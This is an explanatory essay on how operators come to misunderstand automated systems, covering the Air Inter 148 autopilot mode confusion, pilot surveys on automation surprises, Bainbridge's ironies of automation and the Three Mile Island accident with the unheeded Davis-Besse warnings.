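# When operators do not know what their automated systems do: the 737 MAX and other safety-critical cases

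## What operators need to know, and where the knowledge gets lost

Many machines now run themselves most of the time while people supervise them. Airline pilots supervise autopilots, control-room crews supervise reactors, hospital technicians supervise computer-driven radiation machines, and some drivers supervise cars that steer themselves. Office staff have begun to supervise AI agents. They all need to know what the machine will do next, what it does when a sensor fails, and how to stop it. Often they do not know, and this has contributed to some fatal accidents. Human factors, the field that studies how people and machines work together, covers this problem, and accident investigators have found it in one industry after another.

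Every case involves the same parties. The operator is the person at the controls or directly supervising the system. The operating organisation is the airline, utility, hospital or company that runs the system and trains its operators. The maker, usually called the developer in the case of an AI model, designs and sells the system. In most of these industries, a regulator also has to approve the design or can at least demand answers about it.

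An operator predicts what a system will do from a mental model, which is their understanding of how it works. Many errors in mental models concern modes. A mode is a state of an automated system that determines how it responds to an input or situation, so the same turn of a knob can have different effects in different modes. Operators learn the current mode from annunciations, which are lights, sounds or messages that show what the system is doing or that it has failed. Mode confusion occurs when the operator believes the system is in one mode but it is in another.

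An automation surprise occurs when a system does something its operator did not expect and cannot immediately explain. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, a report for NASA on airline cockpits, Woods and Sarter (1998) collected the questions pilots ask when this happens, including "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?" They found the risk greatest when the system acts without an instruction immediately beforehand, its feedback is weak, and the operator's understanding of it has gaps. Crews mostly failed to see from their displays that the system was not doing what they expected. They noticed when the aircraft did something odd, such as flying through the altitude where it should have levelled off, and by then they might have little time to recover.

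### Air Inter 148

On the evening of 20 January 1992 an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter flew into La Bloss, a mountain about 10 nautical miles short of the runway at Strasbourg. Of the 96 people on board, 87 died. After almost two years of work, a French Commission of Investigation reported in *Facts established by the investigation* (1993) that the aircraft had no known failures. The captain had flown the A320 for 162 hours and the co-pilot for 61.

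The crew had planned to come in on a radio beam that guides an aircraft down towards the runway. When the controller warned them of a delay, they switched to an approach without a beam, where the pilots choose the descent and the autopilot flies it. The captain briefed a descent path of 3.3 degrees, a figure that pilots enter on the Flight Control Unit, a panel just below the windscreen. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes the 1992 version of the panel in its study of the accident, *Airbus A320-111*. Two modes shared one control and one small window, and a push-button switched between them. In flight-path-angle mode, the pilot chose an angle in degrees, and the window showed "-3.3". In vertical-speed mode, the pilot chose a rate in hundreds of feet per minute, and the window showed "-33", meaning 3,300 feet per minute.

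That button switched the steering mode as well as the descent mode. The Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) explains that the modes came in pairs, with compass heading tied to vertical speed and track over the ground tied to flight path angle. During the last few minutes the controller had been giving the crew headings to steer, and the captain had flown them in heading mode. Unless he then pressed the button, any descent figure he dialled in was a vertical speed.

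The difference is easy to compute. Descent rate equals ground speed multiplied by the tangent of the descent angle. The aircraft was doing about 170 knots over the ground, or 17,200 feet per minute, and the tangent of 3.3 degrees is 0.0577:

- A descent angle of 3.3 degrees gives 17,200 × 0.0577, or about 990 feet per minute. (The Commission's figure is about 800, for the slower speed of a normal approach.)
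- A setting of "-33" in vertical-speed mode gives 3,300 feet per minute, which at 170 knots is an angle of nearly 11 degrees.

According to the FAA, the aircraft hit the mountain about 45 seconds after it began to descend from 5,000 feet. At 990 feet per minute, it would have lost about 750 feet in that time and would still have been about 1,500 feet above the summit.

The flight recorders did not store which pair of modes was active, so the Commission of Investigation had to infer it from how the aircraft moved. In vertical-speed mode, under the conditions of that flight, the autopilot held a constant pitch correction until the descent rate came within 1,050 feet per minute of the target, then eased off with a small jolt of the elevator. The recording shows such a jolt at about 2,250 feet per minute, which matches a target of 3,300. Angle mode fitted badly, because even the largest angle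 the panel accepted, 9.9 degrees, produced only about 3,050 feet per minute in simulation.

This shows fairly clearly which mode the aircraft was in, but not why it was in that mode. The Commission thought it quite probable that the crew forgot to switch modes, switched incorrectly or entered the wrong value. It considered a failed push-button or a corrupted value very improbable but could not rule out either.

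The pilots also barely communicated, left out required call-outs and concentrated on their lateral position while the aircraft lost height. The aircraft had no ground proximity warning system, which sounds an alarm when terrain is too close. Air Inter had chosen not to install one after trials in the 1970s produced many false alerts. According to the FAA, the investigators concluded that the system would probably have prevented the accident.

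European certification rules required some indication of the active mode, and a button's position was not enough. The A320 showed the mode's name near the number. But in the Commission of Investigation's *Recommendations relating to the ergonomics of the aircraft-crew interface* (1993), the investigators judged that the control's design encouraged mix-ups and that pilots had a poor chance of catching them on the main flight display. Small letters and digits have to be looked at directly and decoded, so a crew that only glances at them can misunderstand what the autopilot is doing.

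### Where the chain breaks

Information about an automated system usually starts with the maker, which gives it to the regulator when seeking approval and to the operating organisation in manuals and bulletins. The operating organisation then trains the operator. The display is a more direct link, since the maker designs it and the operator reads it. Information also travels the other way, when operators report odd events and their reports reach the system's designers.

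Sometimes the display does not show what the system is doing, or does not show it clearly enough for a busy operator to notice. Strasbourg was mainly a failure of this kind. Better training might have helped, but the Commission doubted that any level of training could rule out a lapse in cross-checking.

In other cases, the manual or the training omits the behaviour or misdescribes it. The best-known example is MCAS, the 737 MAX software that moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down without pilot command. Boeing left it out of the pilots' manual. Ordinary courses also leave things out. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that pilots learned a certain number of basic modes on the course and the rest while flying passengers. According to the Commission of Investigation's *Operating context* (1993), Air Inter's A320 training included few approaches of the type flown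 on the night of the accident, and crews seldom flew them in normal service either.

Knowledge can also be lost between the manufacturer and the regulator. A regulator cannot require training on system behaviour it does not know about, or order the underlying fault to be fixed. The evidence from the Strasbourg inquiry concerns gaps in routine reporting more than deliberate withholding. Airbus had its own system for collecting and analysing incidents, kept the French aviation authority informed and discussed the incidents with it at review meetings. Yet the Commission of Investigation found that many technical and operational documents reached neither the authority's technical service nor the state's accident investigators. International rules did not oblige airlines to report incidents, although French law did. The Commission called the gathering and distribution of operating experience "manifestly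 inadequate".

Sometimes the maker does not know either. In September 1992, eight months after the crash, one A320 control panel was found to have a fault that could corrupt the figure a pilot selected before it reached the autopilot. Two software faults in the aircraft's distance-measuring radio, made by Collins, also surfaced only after the accident, though the Commission ruled them out as causes. Seven weeks before the crash, the captain had reported that another A320 he was flying unexpectedly steepened its descent to 5,000 feet per minute. Air Inter and Airbus investigated but could offer only two hypotheses, windshear or his own use of the airbrakes.

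Nobody established what kind of failure that episode was, so it would be wrong to call it a precursor event, meaning an earlier, less harmful failure of the same kind that could have served as a warning. Manufacturers still depend on reports of such episodes, and the Commission warned that reporting channels always understate how often an anomaly occurs. Collins had perhaps 20 reports of an older fault in the same radio and had managed to confirm six.

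### Concealment, omission, bad description and ignorance

These failures look much the same to the operator, who is missing a fact in each case. The remedy depends on who had the fact and why it did not reach the operator.

Concealment means knowing a fact, knowing that another party would want it, and withholding it. The remedy has to deter this. One option is a disclosure duty, which legally obliges a maker to tell a regulator, operating organisation or operator specified facts about a system. The duty needs penalties and some outside access to the maker's records to have much force. In a case of omission, the maker or the airline also knows the fact but leaves it out without meaning to deceive anyone, perhaps because it seemed unimportant or the course was already full. Penalties for deceit do little to prevent omission. A rule on what manuals and courses must contain would do more, particularly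 if someone other than the maker decides what is important.

When a system is badly described, the operator sees the fact but misreads it. The A320's vertical-speed mode was already known, so a disclosure duty would not have saved flight 148. Airbus fixed the display by adding two zeros, so that the window now reads "-3300" instead of "-33". French officials quickly alerted airlines to the risk of confusing the two modes, and had done so by 20 February 1992, according to the Commission of Investigation's *Recommendations concerning the crew* (1993). Rules came much more slowly. No regulator issued an airworthiness directive, the usual way to compel a change to an aircraft type. The FAA's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006), which set requirements for alerts and basic annunciation in autopilots, took effect fourteen years after the crash.

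A maker cannot disclose what it has not found out, so it needs testing, better recording and incident reports to learn what its system does. Sometimes the maker is to blame for not knowing. The Commission thought some of the anomalies in the Collins software could have been avoided with verification procedures already set out in industry standards.

Concealment and omission are the hardest pair to tell apart because both leave the same gap in the manual. Distinguishing them requires evidence of what people at the manufacturer knew and why they acted as they did. The Strasbourg inquiry was not adversarial and did not aim to assign blame. Such an inquiry can establish that a fact did not reach the pilots, but it is poorly suited to establishing that someone withheld it.

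### What automation leaves to people

Operators who receive the facts may still be unready to use them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about process plants and flight decks. A designer who regards people as unreliable automates everything possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection. Broadly, these are watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

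Automation makes it harder for operators to take manual control. An experienced plant operator brings a process smoothly to a new setting with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. This skill fades without use, so a veteran who has spent years watching may perform like a beginner when they have to take over. Knowledge of the process fades too, and Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace it, because people retain what they use. Operators who ran plants by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an emergency leaves no time for this. Takeover also requires more skill than normal operation did, since it usually happens because something has gone wrong.

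Monitoring an automated system is no easier. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm is broken. If a computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, the person cannot check its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control.

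Strasbourg fits this account only in part. The crew faced a rare task with little practice behind them, but the task was to instruct the autopilot correctly and check the result, not to take over after it failed. And 45 seconds is too short to test whether anyone can stay attentive for half an hour. Bainbridge argued from other people's studies and did not measure how often such failures occur. Woods and Sarter found that mix-ups between crews and automation occasionally happened in ordinary flying but mostly did no harm, because skilled people caught them.

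That makes training very important, and Bainbridge's last irony was that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in it. Operators of these systems rarely have to step in, so the work itself gives them little practice. Instructors also cannot teach properties of a system that nobody has discovered, so she wanted operators to go beyond set responses and practise general strategies for solving unfamiliar problems.

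Airlines, however, were under strong economic and competitive pressure to shorten training courses, according to Woods and Sarter. They wrote that when teaching methods improved, airlines tended to use the gain to reach the same standard in less time. Their evidence on this point is largely paraphrased conversation with people in the industry, which shows the direction of the pressure better than its size.

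## What airline pilots knew about their flight computers: experiments and surveys

If airlines cut their courses short, qualified pilots should know less about their aircraft. Researchers have been testing pilots' knowledge since the 1980s, mostly with working airline pilots who had hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Many of these pilots did not know some fairly basic things about how their automation behaved, though nothing in the studies suggests that anyone had kept facts from them.

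Researchers asked most about the flight management system, a set of computers that plans the route, navigates and can steer the aircraft. Pilots use a keyboard with a small screen to enter a whole route, including the altitudes and speeds to meet along the way. They use a separate panel, such as the A320's Flight Control Unit, to set a single heading, speed or altitude, usually because an air traffic controller has changed the plan. Short labels on each pilot's main display name the active modes.

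Modes can also change without a command from the pilot. When the aircraft reaches its selected altitude, the system switches to holding that altitude. Other changes protect the aircraft. For example, if the pilot of a Boeing 737-300 selects too steep a climb, the system abandons the selected climb rate and switches to a mode that keeps the airspeed safe. A pilot who does not know this rule sees no obvious reason for the change.

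### The Boeing 737-300 studies

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, reported three studies of 737-300 pilots. They first sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline, and 135 replied. These pilots had flown the aircraft for an average of 944 hours, but 67 percent agreed that its automation still surprised them, and 45 percent agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. Of the 19 pilots with previous experience of computerised cockpits, 11 percent agreed with the second statement, compared with 54 percent of those without it.

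The researchers also asked pilots for specific incidents. The largest group involved vertical navigation, in which the computer calculates the descent path. Pilots often could not picture this path, so they could not predict what the aircraft would do. One crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but a controller stopped their climb at 29,000 and they did not update the cruise altitude in the computer. When the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level and slowed from 280 knots to 190 while the pilots tried to work out why. Once they started the descent themselves, the aircraft descended at 6,000 feet per minute to regain the computer's path and accelerated to its speed limit.

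Another 54 reports arose because the airline was using three slightly different versions of the software, which required different formats for the same entry. The message "Invalid Entry" did not help pilots find the right format. A further 28 reports described mode changes that the pilots had not commanded.

For the second study, Sarter watched 10 crews learning to fly the 737-300. They learned the basic operations quickly but still struggled in the later sessions with how the parts of the system worked together. Some could describe what the automatic throttle did in a normal takeoff but could not apply this to an aborted one. Many crews paired a pilot new to computerised cockpits with one who already knew them, and the newcomer sometimes held back questions for fear of slowing the course.

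The third study was an experiment with 20 pilots. Fourteen had an average of about 1,000 hours in computerised cockpits, and six were finishing their training on the 737-300. Each flew a one-hour simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco while the researchers introduced problems and asked questions. A flight instructor had helped design the tasks, so at least some instructors knew the answers. The pilots coped well with routine work, such as changing the route or flying a holding pattern.

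The pilots did much worse on a question about an aborted takeoff. During a 737-300's takeoff, the automatic throttle drives the engines to takeoff power. Below 64 knots, it will push the throttle levers forward again if a pilot pulls them back without disconnecting it. Above that speed, the levers stay where the pilot puts them. The researchers asked the pilots how they would abort at 40 knots. Sixteen of the 20 said they would pull back the throttles, reverse the thrust and brake, but did not mention disconnecting the automatic throttle. When the researchers prompted them, three realised their mistake and two said they might hold the levers back by hand. The other four pilots gave the right answer at once, although one of them thought disconnecting the automatic throttle was just standard procedure and did not know the reason for it.

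Late in an approach, while the autopilot is following the radio beams to the runway, a controller may order a sudden turn to avoid another aircraft. The crew then has to leave this autopilot mode immediately. Of 20 pilots, three knew all three ways to do this, three knew two, and seven knew none. The other seven suggested at least one method that would work and at least one that would not.

The researchers also simulated a failure of the beam that guides the descent, and some symbols then vanished from the main display. A few pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at the display.

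Experience helped with some tasks. All six trainees, but only five of the 14 experienced pilots, were wrong about what happens when a pilot selects too steep a climb. Every experienced pilot could program an intermediate descent to avoid traffic, while five of the trainees could not. But Sarter and Woods found major differences between the groups on only three tasks, and the aborted takeoff was not one of them. That makes sense if pilots learn from the situations they meet, since they rarely abort a takeoff.

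The 20 pilots were volunteers, and even in a random sample of that size, 16 out of 20 would be compatible with a true share of anywhere between about 56 and 94 percent. The pilots were also only asked about the aborted takeoff and did not have to perform it, so a pilot who felt the levers moving forward might have reacted in time. In service, a second pilot would have been there to catch the error. The researchers could not use video, because pilots and their unions were unlikely to agree to it, so nobody can recheck the observer's notes. The exact percentages therefore should not be given much weight. The finding that experienced pilots had such gaps in their knowledge is much better supported, because the questionnaire and the training sessions revealed many of the same problems.

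### Whether pilots knew about their gaps

After the simulated flight, some participants made comments such as "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods suspected that many pilots were overconfident, partly because the pilots in the experiment had done worse than earlier surveys suggested. This is weak evidence because it compares one group's opinion of itself with another group's performance.

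The explanation is still plausible. Pilots can get by with a few familiar methods, and when the keyboard becomes too much trouble they can switch to the simpler panel. This is often sensible, but it means they seldom discover what they have misunderstood. If the displays do not show clearly what the automation is doing, pilots may also learn little from the unusual events they do encounter.

Better evidence comes from Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, who asked the same pilots both to rate their knowledge and to use it. They collected questionnaires from 202 airline pilots and could use 178. Each pilot had to explain three of five events in which a properly working system had surprised a crew. Only eight pilots rated their knowledge of automation as "small" or "very small". Their explanations were a good deal less impressive:

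| What the aircraft did | Why | Pilots who gave only acceptable explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Flew through the radio beam leading to the runway | The turn was too sharp for the speed and the autopilot's bank limit | 83% |
| Kept climbing after the pilot selected a lower altitude | The system was already capturing the first altitude and ignored the new one | 49% |
| Flew straight ahead after takeoff when the pilot selected a turn | The autopilot does not turn until the aircraft reaches a set height | 48% |
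| Did not join the approach to a new runway | The change left a gap in the stored route, so the computer held the last heading | 29% |
| Missed altitude limits during a programmed descent | Its position, height and speed can put a limit out of reach, and the calculation is hidden | 21% |

Most pilots understood the first event, overshooting the radio beam, because a pilot flying by hand would overshoot it for much the same reasons as the autopilot. Nothing in manual flying resembles the next two events. The last two depend on how the computer stores a route and calculates with it, which pilots cannot readily see from the cockpit.

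Mauro and colleagues found no significant relationship between these scores and rank, years of flying, flight hours, experience with automation or where pilots said they had learned about automation. But pilots' ratings of the flight management system's reliability, predictability, complexity and understandability accounted for about 29 percent of the variation in overall scores, and those who considered the system more predictable gave better explanations. Understanding a system probably makes it look predictable, rather than the other way round, but one questionnaire cannot establish this.

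This was a written exercise, and some events may not have applied to the aircraft a pilot was flying at the time. The researchers also counted blank answers as wrong, even though a pilot might have skipped a question out of boredom rather than ignorance. These problems probably lowered the scores somewhat, but they do not obviously explain why scores fell so steeply from the simplest event to the most complex.

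### Surprises in ordinary flying

In *Automation surprise*, De Boer and Hurts surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that automation surprised each pilot about three times a year. Surprises were more common among pilots with less flying experience, in more complex modes and during duty periods longer than eight hours. Experience may therefore help pilots avoid surprises more than it helps them explain surprises, though the survey and the written exercise measured different things.

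About 90 percent of the surprises did not put the aircraft into an undesired state, and only one caused damage. Using the same survey, De Boer and Dekker (2017) calculated in *Models of Automation Surprise* that a pilot would have a surprise serious enough to report about once every three years, or roughly 330 a year for an airline with 1,000 pilots.

De Boer and Dekker used the survey to compare two explanations of why automation surprises pilots. In the first, pilots trust automation too much and stop checking it, until a contradiction sharply reduces their trust. In the second, pilots interpret what they see through their existing understanding of the system until the mismatch becomes too large to ignore. The researchers favoured the second. In the survey, 59 percent of pilots reported no loss of trust after their latest surprise, and 89 percent had noticed the problem themselves.

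Their evidence on causes is weaker. Pilots blamed a system malfunction in 63 percent of the 180 events. The researchers interpreted this as pilots misunderstanding the systems, reasoning that certified aircraft systems rarely fail. But nobody inspected the systems, and the researchers were in effect rejecting the most common answer in their survey.

Their comparison of excessive trust with lack of knowledge also has a problem. They reported lack of knowledge as a cause in 19 percent of cases and excessive trust in 12 percent. Pilots could name several causes, so there were 315 answers for 180 events, and the 12 percent is the 38 mentions of excessive trust divided by all 315 answers. As a share of events, it would be 21 percent. If the 19 percent is already a share of events, pilots mentioned the two causes about equally often.

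Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, studied 234 surprises that airline crews described in American incident reports from 2012, and could trace the trigger in 213. Inappropriate actions by pilots had set off 66 percent of these. In 24 percent, the trigger was apparently the automation or another aircraft system, although the reports seldom contained enough detail to confirm a fault. So although a reported "malfunction" is often a misunderstanding, it is probably wrong to assume that every one is.

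In about half of the reports that began with a pilot's action, the crew was trying to follow an instruction from air traffic control. More than half of all the surprises came during arrival and approach, when controllers make many changes and pilots have less time to enter them.

The reports also show a weakness of asking pilots about their surprises. In 63 percent of the reported cases where an aircraft went off course, controllers noticed before the pilots did, but no pilot in the Dutch survey mentioned a controller discovering the problem. The difference may partly arise because crews tend to report the more serious events to a safety database. But pilots also cannot describe a surprise they never noticed, and they may prefer to remember the ones they caught themselves.

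The 737-300 is an old aircraft, and its automation does not represent every later design. The two American researchers later collected reports of surprises from pilots of the Airbus A320, whose automation has more autonomy and authority. The particular gaps in pilots' knowledge may well have changed in newer aircraft, but the Dutch pilots, who mostly flew later types including the 737NG, Boeing 777 and Airbus A330, still reported surprises.

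### Training time or design

The pilots may only have needed longer courses. Petitt (2019) surveyed pilots for a doctoral dissertation, *Safety Culture, Training, Understanding, Aviation Passion*, and found that training had the greatest influence on their understanding of their aircraft. The pilots reported on both their training and their understanding themselves, so those who felt well trained may just have felt knowledgeable too. Still, the experienced pilots in the simulator did better on some tasks, which suggests that practice can close at least part of the gap.

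The result from Mauro and colleagues on sources of training is weak evidence against this, because they asked where pilots had learned about automation, not how long their courses were or what they covered. In fact, they blamed courses that teach only how to carry out set procedures. They wanted pilots to learn what each mode controls, which data it uses, what its target is and what it does when it reaches or misses that target. A course could cover this without teaching the underlying engineering, but it would probably need more time than one that taught only a list of procedures.

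Other evidence points to the design of the displays. *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008), a Flight Safety Foundation article, describes a simulator experiment reported in 1995 in which researchers triggered vertical mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. The display announced every change normally, yet 11 of the 12 pilots strayed significantly from their intended path. Boeing researchers found that pilots missed 30 to 40 percent of mode changes even though a green box appeared briefly around each new label. A signal that trained pilots miss this often is a poor one, even if pilots with better knowledge of the system might know when to look for it.

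Designers also choose how many modes a system has. A typical airliner had about 25, according to the Boeing researchers, who were working on a replacement with seven. Engineers from NASA and the avionics company Rockwell Collins used software to explore a simplified model of a regional jet's flight guidance system. They found hidden modes, pilot inputs that the system ignored, and unexpected ways of entering and leaving modes.

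The FAA's Human Factors Team published a review of how crews interact with modern flight decks in 1996, and Woods and Sarter took part. A government and industry group formed in 2006 to update the team's recommendations. Before it finished, the group acknowledged major improvements in design, training and operational use over the previous decade but said that incident reports showed crews still having trouble with the automation. In its 2013 report on flight path management, which De Boer and Dekker quote, the group concluded that the resulting errors persisted despite training and that "it has not been possible to mitigate them completely through training". The group thought training could improve but that such complex systems also needed other remedies.

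A training manager told Woods and Sarter, "They're building a system that takes more time than we have for training people." On that view, training time and design are hard to separate, because the design determines how much pilots have to learn. The evidence fits this view better than an explanation based on training time or design alone. How much each contributes is unclear, because none of these studies compared a longer course with a simpler system.

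## Three Mile Island, 1979: a misleading light and a warning that was not passed on

Unclear displays and inadequate training also contributed to the worst accident in the history of American commercial nuclear power, at the Three Mile Island plant near Middletown, Pennsylvania. Eighteen months earlier, a crew at another plant with the same kind of reactor had made the same mistake. The manufacturer's engineers had written advice on how to avoid it, but the advice never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

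Two weeks after the accident, President Carter appointed the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), better known as the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, the mathematician John Kemeny. It collected more than 150 formal depositions and interviews and issued its report in October.

### The stuck valve

A reactor of this type heats water to about 600 degrees Fahrenheit and keeps it under enough pressure to stop it boiling. The hot water passes through steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water to drive the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer controls the pressure. It normally holds water with steam above it, and a relief valve at the top opens if the pressure rises too far. The fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, at first about 6 percent of full output, so the fuel must stay under water.

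At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the plant stopped pumping water to the steam generators. *An extremely small malfunction ... and then something terrible happened* (Kemeny, 1979) called the initial fault "extremely small and unimportant". *General Public Utilities Corp. v. United States* (Troutman, 1982), a court ruling on the accident, describes how the turbine shut down and heat built up in the reactor, which raised the pressure. The relief valve opened and the reactor shut itself down, both as designed. Within seconds the pressure had fallen far enough for the valve to close again. The control system cut the electricity that held it open, but the valve stuck open.

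A light on the control panel came on when the valve received power to open and went out when the power stopped. It therefore showed the command sent to the valve, and nothing on the panel directly showed the valve's position. When the light went out, the operators thought the valve was closed, but reactor water escaped through it for the next two hours and twenty minutes.

About two minutes into the accident, the falling pressure automatically started high pressure injection, a set of emergency pumps that force water into the reactor. The operators soon cut the flow back sharply because a gauge showed the water level rising. The gauge measured the level in the pressurizer, and the reactor itself had no water gauge. The pressurizer's level was normally a fair guide to how much water the whole system held, but it was a very bad one while the valve at the top of the pressurizer was open. As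 the pressure dropped, water elsewhere in the system began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer and towards the open valve, so the gauge rose even as the system lost water.

The crew's training made this worse. They had learned not to let the pressurizer fill completely, because without the steam cushion they would struggle to control the pressure. So they saw the rising water level as the danger and the emergency pumps as its cause.

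The operators could in principle have worked out that the reactor's water was turning to steam. The panel showed the water's temperature and pressure, but, as the Kemeny Commission pointed out, nothing directly showed that the two together meant boiling. At the normal pressure of roughly 2,150 pounds per square inch, water boils at nearly 650 degrees. At 1,300 pounds it boils below 580. A reading of 600 degrees is therefore normal at the higher pressure but a sign of boiling at the lower one, so the operators had to compare two instruments and know the boiling point. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the control room had no system for silencing the unimportant ones.

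At about 6:20 the crew closed a backup valve on the same line, which stopped the leak. By then the water had dropped below the top of the fuel, and the reactor was badly damaged.

The building contained most of the radiation. The Kemeny Commission gave one projection of 0.7 additional cancer deaths among the about two million people living within 50 miles, of whom about 325,000 would die of cancer anyway. It considered the main health effect to be severe but short-lived mental stress. It estimated the direct financial cost at $1 billion to $2 billion, even if the reactor could run again.

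### What "operator error" leaves out

Other investigations had already blamed the operators. The Kemeny Commission agreed that the accident would have been fairly insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but it did not think this explained much. It found that their training was "greatly deficient" for serious accidents and that the written procedures could be read as instructions to do what they did.

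Regulators and the industry had concentrated on the worst equipment failure they could imagine, such as a break in one of the large pipes that carry cooling water. A large break leaves no time for people to act, so the equipment has to respond automatically. Small leaks are more likely and develop slowly, and the response may depend on the crew, but the industry had studied them much less. Bainbridge later criticised much the same division of work between machines and people. Roger Mattson, a safety director at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator, testified that the prevailing mindset had been to treat the operator as "a force for good". On that view, it was cautious for designers to leave operators out of their calculations.

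The Three Mile Island operators had practised on a simulator owned by the reactor's maker, Babcock & Wilcox (B&W). Before the accident, the simulator could not reproduce a fall in pressure while the pressurizer level rose, so the operators could not learn from practice that the two could happen together.

### Davis-Besse and the memos

A similar incident had already happened on 24 September 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a B&W reactor. According to the Kemeny Commission, a relief valve stuck open, the pressure fell, the pressurizer level rose and the operators wrongly interfered with the emergency cooling. But the plant was running at only 9 percent of full power, and the crew closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes. Three Mile Island was close to full power, and its valve stayed open about seven times as long.

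Joseph Kelly, a B&W engineer who had looked into the Davis-Besse incident, wrote to seven colleagues on 1 November 1977. He asked whether the company was giving its customers enough guidance and proposed a rule that the emergency pumps, once started, should stay on until both the pressure and the pressurizer level were recovering. Frank Walters, in customer support, replied that the Davis-Besse operators had acted correctly given their training. The training, he explained, assumed that pressure and level would move in the same direction during a leak, an assumption that the Davis-Besse incident had just shown to be false.

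Bert Dunn, who managed B&W's analysis of emergency cooling, had encouraged Kelly to write, and on 9 February 1978 he sent a memo of his own to the company's licensing manager. *Operator Interruption of High Pressure Injection* (Dunn, 1978) described "a serious concern" that operators might stop the pumps too early. Dunn called it "mandatory" to maintain full flow until the flow could make up for all the heat from the reactor. He also warned that the same event at full power would quite possibly, and perhaps probably, have uncovered the fuel. A week later, after talking to the customer department, he revised his rule so that operators could reduce the flow once the water was at least 50 degrees below its boiling point at the current pressure. The revised rule would have made operators check this margin, which the panel did not display.

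The customer department did not pass the advice on to the plants. Its staff worried that leaving the pumps running would fill the pressurizer completely and force water through the relief valves, perhaps damaging equipment. In August 1978 its manager, Donald Hallman, referred the question to the group responsible for how the plant's systems worked together. He acknowledged that Dunn's memos raised the possibility of uncovering the fuel and that his department had not told the plants to change anything. The question was still unsettled on 28 March 1979.

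Hallman's question was reasonable, but it needed a quick answer. Dunn could identify the danger but could not send instructions to customers himself. The people who could send them thought his advice might cause a different problem, and the group they asked to decide treated the request as routine. The Kemeny Commission called this a lack of "closure", meaning that people raised important safety questions and studied them to some extent but did not reach a decision.

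The memos read like an unresolved technical disagreement, in which Dunn understood the danger but some of his colleagues did not. B&W had something to lose by sending the advice, since it would have told customers that their crews had learned a wrong assumption, but the memos do not show anyone withholding it to protect the company. The failure looks more like omission than concealment, although even omission implies a decision that B&W does not seem to have made.

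The NRC, the regulator, had also investigated the Davis-Besse event, but neither it nor B&W told utilities what operators should do in such an event. NRC staff had warned internally that operators might respond wrongly to certain small leaks, but those warnings were not passed on either.

A federal rule known as Part 21 already required makers to report defects that could create a substantial safety hazard. *B&W Analyses of the September 24, 1977 Accident at Davis-Besse* (Denton, 1980) records that NRC commissioner John Ahearne asked his staff about B&W's internal analyses in July 1979, after newspapers reported on them. That autumn, NRC investigators spent about a month on whether the company had broken the rule (NRC, *Babcock & Wilcox NPGD/Possible Violation of 10 CFR Part 21*, 1980). By then the rule could be used only to assign blame. It had depended on B&W recognising that it had something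 to report, and B&W was still arguing about that when the accident happened.

### The owner sues

General Public Utilities (GPU), which owned the plant, sued B&W for $4 billion over the accident. B&W's failure to pass on the Davis-Besse lesson became a central part of the case. B&W blamed GPU and its operators. Owen's 1982 ruling, *Opinion and Order*, allowed the case to continue, and the trial began that autumn.

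The two companies settled in January 1983. B&W agreed to give GPU rebates of up to $37 million on services and equipment over ten years (*Three Mile Island suit resolved out of court*, The Christian Science Monitor, 1983). That was less than 1 percent of the claim, and GPU had to keep buying from B&W to collect it. Because the companies settled, the court never decided whether B&W should have warned its customers.

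GPU also sued the NRC for failing to warn it about safety hazards and design defects. According to ELR's *General Pub. Utils. Corp. v. United States* (1984), an appeals court dismissed the claim because the law protects federal agencies from such claims when they are exercising their discretion. The court did not decide whether the NRC should have given a warning. These two cases would have given makers and regulators little financial reason to pass on the next warning faster.

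### Utilities inspecting each other

The accident gave the utilities a much stronger reason, because it had damaged public confidence in every nuclear plant, including those of companies that had done nothing wrong. Before the end of 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they fund themselves. They gave it what the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* calls "ample authority to bring pressure for change" on individual members.

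INPO took on the job of warning other plants about incidents, which nobody had done after Davis-Besse. Plants report unusual events to INPO, its staff work out which ones matter elsewhere, and it sends warnings and recommendations to all its members. When its inspectors visit a plant, they check whether the plant has acted on these. Operators in Pennsylvania could now learn of an incident in Ohio without waiting for the manufacturer to resolve an internal disagreement. INPO's staff still have to recognise that an incident is important, which B&W's customer department failed to do even though it had the facts.

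Training also changed. In the 1980s the NRC required simulators that reproduce a plant's own control room, and American crews now practise on them. They can rehearse combined faults, such as a stuck valve and a misleading gauge, including some they may never meet at work. *Member services*, published by INPO, lists accrediting training among the organisation's main activities, along with monitoring performance, support visits and peer reviews.

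In a peer review, a team that includes experienced staff from other plants watches a plant at work and reports its weaknesses to the management. INPO then gives the plant a score, with 1 the best, but does not publish the scores or the reports. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributed INPO's influence to private criticism and the active involvement of chief executives from every American nuclear station, rather than to penalties or public embarrassment. A chief executive may be uncomfortable having a bad plant when the other executives know that an accident there could hurt them all.

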